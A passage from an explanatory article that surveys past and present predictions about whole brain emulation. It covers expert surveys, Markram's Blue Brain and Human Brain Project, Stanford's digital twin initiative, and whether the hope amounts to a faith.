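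The institute has a stake in the answer because one of its researchers, Anton Arkhipov, builds mouse brain models and co-wrote the survey behind the article. The estimate for small animals looks plausible if "emulation" means an improved version of the existing fly model, with a body and a wider range of behaviours. It looks much less certain if the emulated fly also has to learn, get hungry and respond to its own neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still has no standard test to distinguish these achievements.

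The claim that human brain emulation is a matter of "when, not if" goes further than the evidence. It would depend on inferring what neurons do from how they look, and nobody has shown that this works for a whole nervous system, even the worm's, where researchers can check the inferences one neuron at a time.

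## Who has believed in it, what they promised and what followed

Confident predictions about copying the brain are almost as old as electronic computers. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a theory that treated a neuron as a switch, which turns on if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, the neuron computes "and" if the threshold is two and "or" if it is one. Networks of such switches can compute any formula made from "and", "or" and "not", so it seemed that a machine made of switches might think as brains do.

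Research on real neurons soon complicated this view. In 1959 McCulloch, Pitts and two colleagues reported that a frog's eye picks out features such as small, dark, moving spots before it sends anything to the brain. One of the colleagues, Jerome Lettvin, later said the result disappointed Pitts because logic seemed to play a smaller part than he had expected.

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple learning network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had modelled loosely on the brain. Simulated on an IBM computer, it learned in about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons can't compute some basic functions,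 including exclusive-or, and interest in neural networks slumped until the 1980s.

Today's language models are distant descendants of the perceptron, and they can write, as promised. Believers can fairly point out that a promise may look ridiculous for decades and then partly come true. But this one took more than sixty years, and the models that partly fulfilled it are only inspired by the brain, not built to mimic it.

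Ray Kurzweil thinks the cortex repeats one simple pattern recogniser. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, with much of the knowledge coming from reverse-engineering the brain. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and thought the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for uploading a person. When PZ Myers attacked him in 2010 for promising to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade, Kurzweil replied that he had meant understanding its basic principles and had said two decades, which puts the deadline at about 2030.

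Neuroscientists are not on course to reverse-engineer the brain by Ray Kurzweil's deadline, since they still have no accepted theory of what the neocortex computes. But AI has improved so fast that his prediction of human-level machines by 2029 no longer looks eccentric. If it comes true, reverse-engineering the brain will have contributed little, though he expected it to help.

### What the surveys found

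The best-known figures on how many experts shared this hope come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. They also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such a machine existing.

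| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Named whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | No separate figure |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 46% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | No separate figure |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 0% |
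| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 29% |

Many fewer people named emulation than cognitive science (48%) or algorithms from computational neuroscience (42%), the option closest to brain-like AGI. People who favoured a particular approach didn't give noticeably earlier or later dates than anyone else.

The overall figure of 29% depends heavily on who replied. Attendees of the AGI conferences received a fifth of the invitations but sent 42% of the replies and cast about two-thirds of the votes for emulation. Müller and Bostrom had hosted those conferences in Oxford, and Bostrom had co-written the roadmap for emulating brains. The attendees were probably more likely than other AI researchers to have heard the case for emulation and found it attractive.

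Luck can't easily explain the gap between the groups, even though the samples are small. If each of the 29 most cited authors had had a 29% chance of naming emulation, the probability that none of them would do so is

$$0.71^{29} \approx 0.00005$$

or about 1 in 20,000.

Non-response is harder to allow for than chance. About 33 of the 111 people at the AGI conferences named emulation, and 39 didn't reply. The true share was 30% if none of those 39 would have named it, and 65% if all of them would have. For the most cited authors, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 71%. The true shares are unlikely to be near these extremes, but the replies alone can't rule them out. Müller and Bostrom urged 28 non-respondents by personal email to reply, but only three answered. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had argued against rule-based AI, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire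 biased.

A tick is also rather vague evidence of belief, since it meant only that emulation might be among the largest contributors, not that it would work if everything else failed. Some people seem to have ticked boxes loosely, too: 18% chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% said the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%.

The survey shows only that in 2012 emulation had a following among AGI enthusiasts that it lacked among the eminent AI researchers who replied. This isn't strong evidence that the eminent researchers were right, since experts were poor at predicting which approaches would succeed. Only 40% of all the replies named artificial neural networks, which were about to produce most of the next decade's progress.

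An older poll dealt more directly with understanding the brain. Participants voted using wireless devices at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them.

| Earliest date | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence (123 votes) | People understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate thought (89 votes) | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought (110 votes) |
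|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 7% | 28% | 25% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |

Nearly half the voters expected that within 50 years people would understand the brain well enough to simulate thought, but fewer than a fifth expected a machine that could simulate every aspect of intelligence by then. The two questions had different numbers of voters, and the second described a harder task. Still, many voters apparently didn't think that understanding the brain would quickly lead to a machine with all its abilities. The 12 people who expected the brain's architecture to be understood within ten years were wrong.

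Neither group of voters was mostly brain scientists. Only three of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom came from biology or neuroscience. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists and got 312 responses, 33 from specialists in how the brain stores memories and 279 from people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference.

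They asked the neuroscientists to imagine a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain and plenty of recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory use these to create an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the same animal's cells, the median rose to 62%. The question was whether the map and recordings would contain enough information, leaving aside whether anyone could collect it all from a human. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* nevertheless reported the 40% as the probability that people might one day emulate a human brain.

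The respondents' median years for a 50% chance of an actual emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They gave a human emulation a 10% chance by 2075. Only about a tenth of them put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%.

These results also have a problem with self-selection. The response rate was 12% among the memory specialists and 7% among the others, even with payments of $75 and $20. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the bias towards fans of emulation. However, one member of the team works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death, and Gizmodo notes that Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote *The Future Loves You*, a book about brain preservation.

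The respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The neuroscientists seem to fall into two camps, with few near the median. A more reliable finding is that even respondents who took emulation seriously mostly expected the emulation of a human brain to be far in the future.

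### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), offered a much shorter timetable. He founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. In July 2009 he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was "not impossible" and that "we can do it in 10 years". Fildes (2009) reported for the BBC, in *10-year countdown on a working artificial brain*, that Markram also promised to send a hologram to speak at TED when the ten years were up. Seed Magazine once asked him what a simulation of a full brain might do, and he replied, "Everything. I mean everything", according to the speaker profile for his talk *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009).

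That November, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. The simulation had more than a billion neurons and won the Gordon Bell Prize, a major award in supercomputing. In an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer, Markram called Modha's paper a "hoax" and a "scam" (Sejnowski 2010, *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*).

Modha and Markram disagreed about how much detail a copy of the brain needs. Modha's neurons were points with simplified spikes, while Markram's had branching dendrites and a full range of ion channels. On the roadmap's eleven-level scale, Modha was working at level 4 and Markram at about level 5. Sejnowski wanted them to compare their models directly, which might have shown how much function is lost by simplifying the cells. He added that neither model had senses or muscles, that both lacked important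 structures outside the cortex, and that their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like the brain activity of a waking cat.

The science journalist John Horgan thought the charge of deception also applied to Markram himself. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, he compared brain simulations to the imitation planes that Melanesian islanders built from palm fronds after the Second World War, which had the right parts in roughly the right places but couldn't fly. He also recalled that Minsky and Herbert Simon had predicted artificial brains decades earlier. This point is a little unfair to people who want to copy the brain, since both men worked mostly on programs that manipulate symbols. Their record shows that AI researchers in general have been too optimistic.

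Modha had also predicted that by 2019 the largest supercomputer would be able to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time. In 2024, the Fudan group's human-scale model still ran about 120 times slower than real time.

Blue Brain's main scientific result appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2015. Markram and more than 80 colleagues had reconstructed about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They inferred most of those connections rather than measuring them. They filled the volume with digital copies of about a thousand reconstructed cells, found where branches came close together, and removed contacts until the numbers agreed with experiments. The model reproduced several laboratory findings that its builders hadn't fitted it to. It also predicted that changing the calcium level would switch the tissue between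 synchronised and more independent firing.

This was careful work, and it tested whether modellers can fill in missing data by rule. But six years into the ten, the slice did no recognisable task and contained about one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. The ten years ended in July 2019 without an artificial human brain or a hologram. By Blue Brain's last years, the team had a model of about 4 million rat neurons, roughly one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

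### The Human Brain Project

By then Markram had won funding for a far larger project and lost control of it. In January 2013, after a two-year contest, the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for one of two grants worth about a billion euros each. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* described the Commission as telling him to prove his claim. Many neuroscientists were already in uproar, partly because money for other research was short.

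Markram argued that if brains follow enough organising rules, researchers can predict most of a brain's structure without measuring every part of it. In an article on the website of Weizmann USA, he says that his team had discovered some of these rules after nearly 20 years of measuring neurons one at a time. He also pointed to the pace of progress. In 2005 modelling a single neuron took a powerful computer and a three-year PhD, and a few years later his group could model whole circuits. But building models faster doesn't show that the rules are correct, and a wrong rule would produce the same error in billions of cells.

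The uproar peaked in July 2014, when neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter that eventually gathered about 800 signatures. A plan to remove research on cognition from the project's core had prompted the letter. The signatories said the project was too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it. Peter Dayan, one of the neuroscientists who developed the reward-prediction account of dopamine, called the goal of a large-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature". In 2015, an independent mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. The project replaced its leadership and turned from simulating a human brain to building shared tools, above all a digital platform called EBRAINS. It ended in September 2023, having spent about €600 million.

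Defenders of the Human Brain Project judge it by its later aims, and say it failed only at an earlier aim that it was right to abandon. The project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, supported two large systems of brain-like chips, and developed models of individual patients' brains that may help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. In March 2023 Amunts, Axer and colleagues published *The coming decade of digital brain research*, which presented a vision for neuroscience that combines brain research with computing.

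That is a reasonable defence of the spending, but making it means accepting the criticism of the promise. The epilepsy models, for example, represent patches of cortex rather than single neurons. They can be medically useful without bringing anyone closer to an emulation.

Markram made the promise four years before the European money arrived, and Blue Brain continued under his direction, with Swiss funding, until the end of 2024. These facts weaken the argument his supporters could make that the promise never had a fair trial because the European-funded project abandoned it after two years. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that builds on Blue Brain's work, opened in March 2025, according to Mindplex's *Open Brain Institute launches digital brain research program* (2025). The institute offers scientists tools for building digital brain models and running experiments on them.

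### Stanford's digital twin

Stanford University announced a large project on 2 November 2026 that takes almost the reverse of Markram's approach. Markram built upwards from cells, while Stanford's researchers will record the activity of whole living brains and train an AI model to predict it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they plan to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. One person is awake for that many hours in about two and a half years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are the main donors, with a further gift from Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford won't disclose the amount.

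The project has ten campaigns, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. They do this in two kinds of scanner, one after the other. A powerful MRI machine tracks blood flow to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head track brain activity to within about a millisecond.

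Neither scanner can resolve a single neuron. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes to get around this with a "super-resolution" hypothesis. A model that has to match the fine spatial data, the fine timing and the person's behaviour all at once may also have to get right the details the scanners miss, and so rival recordings from inside the brain.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's feasibility and scientific usefulness. One obvious doubt concerns the super-resolution hypothesis. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and if half of them fire, blood flow may look much the same whichever half it is. The magnetic sensors add timing, but they too pick up the combined effect of many thousands of cells. Even a recording of every cell may not identify the circuit, because very different circuits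 can produce the same activity. Combining two blurred measurements may therefore still leave a vast number of possible circuits.

Stanford already has a more detailed model, Andreas Tolias's "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which the host describes in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's 2025 podcast *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The model learned from recordings of individual neurons, which researchers can't make throughout a healthy person's brain.

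Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a 2026 review that the quality of a digital twin depends more on how completely researchers can measure the brain than on computing power, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They reserve the term for a model of one person that keeps changing as new data from that person's brain arrive. By this definition, a general model trained on 100 people would not yet be a digital twin.

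Stanford has promised something more modest than Markram did, and easier to check, though even complete success would produce only a simulation. The researchers intend to test the model on conditions it wasn't trained on and on other groups' data, compare it with simpler models, and release their data and code. Recordings from epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains would be a good test of super-resolution.

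### Why people want it

The leaders of the largest projects have rarely said that AGI was their main goal. Markram told his TED audience that a synthetic brain would help find treatments for mental illness, and Fildes reports that Markram estimated that two billion people have some kind of brain impairment. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute (2026) says that Stanford's project will "accelerate treatments for brain disorders". In 2010, Sejnowski doubted that anyone needed an artificial human brain, since there are plenty of humans. He hoped that knowledge of the brain would lead to practical devices, such as cars that share news of road conditions.

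Other people want to survive death. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which awarded a prize for a way of preserving brains with chemicals and cold. Supporters hope that someone will later read the preserved brain and run it as software. In Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?*, Hayworth says that a person who chooses the procedure "is electing to 'hit pause'". The start-up Nectome, which works on the same technique, received a $1 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health. According to epocrates (2026), Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025, and he says that those who had thought about preservation tended to be more receptive to it.

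A newer motive for emulating brains is to make AI safer. When Schons began researching emulation, he mainly wanted to limit the dangers of advanced AI. He thought AI systems might share human values if thought and behaviour were transferred to them directly from human brains. He has become less sure of this because other AI is developing so quickly, and he now emphasises emulation's value to science. An accurate emulation would let researchers run experiments that are slow, expensive or impossible in a living brain, including experiments on mental illness.

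The standard of success depends on the motive. A generic emulation that could learn would satisfy someone who wants AGI, but it would be useless to someone who wants to wake up in it with her own memories. A psychiatrist might be content with an accurate model of a few circuits. Someone concerned with safety needs an emulation that has decent values and arrives before more dangerous systems do. A project can therefore meet its own goals and do little for the hope of AGI, as the later Human Brain Project did.

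### Is it a faith?

Some critics think the wish to survive explains the whole enterprise. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls the pursuit of digital consciousness a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul. The religion scholar Robert Geraci similarly argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil reproduce the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, in which a troubled world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies.

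The resemblance holds when people talk about uploading themselves. It is weaker for the hope of AGI, because a generic emulation wouldn't save anyone's life. Nor does the resemblance show whether emulation would work. People wanted to fly long before they could, and myths about flight were no evidence against aeroplanes. But a strong wish can make people careless with evidence, which is a good reason to discount forecasts by anyone who hopes to benefit personally.

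A more serious accusation is that no failure ever counts against the belief. "People will emulate a brain some day" has no deadline, so Markram's missed date doesn't refute it. The opposite claim, that nobody will ever do it, can't be confirmed by waiting either. The fallback claim is even harder to refute, since nobody can test it until everything else has failed. Local culture also seems to matter, because people with the same evidence react differently. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on emulating small animals, says in the McGovern Institute's article that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while in Boston he tends to get suspicious looks.

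Supporters reply that they make claims other people can check. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation research, runs a Brain Emulation Challenge in which researchers try to reconstruct artificial brains from simulated data. Because the organisers made the brains, they know the right answers and can show where a method goes wrong. The Brain Preservation Foundation says it will campaign for preservation services for the general public only if scientists confirm that preserved brains contain useful information, such as memories.

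Both commitments are weaker than they sound. A method could pass the challenge and still fail on real tissue if real neurons differ from the simulated ones in ways that matter. The foundation would also accept a "minority neuroscience consensus", which a small group of enthusiasts might be able to provide.

The behaviour of individual believers is better evidence against the charge. Schons considered emulation absurd until cheaper ways of mapping brains appeared, so he changed his mind for a reason that others can examine. Deng treats the failure to emulate *C. elegans* as proof that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information, and he proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the entire worm as it behaves. Scientists normally revise their plans in this way when an experiment fails, though a critic could call it moving the goalposts.

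Researchers can't keep adding detail after each failure indefinitely, because each addition gives them more to measure, and nobody could collect data on every molecule in a human brain. Each addition therefore makes the hope less practical.

Some of the promises can be checked soon. Eon promised its mouse by the spring of 2028, and Kurzweil promised an understanding of the brain by about 2030. The median neuroscientist surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues was 90% confident that a worm would be emulated by 2055. If a serious, well-funded attempt has not produced one by then, anyone still promising an emulated human brain within a few decades will find it hard to deny that the belief rests on faith.
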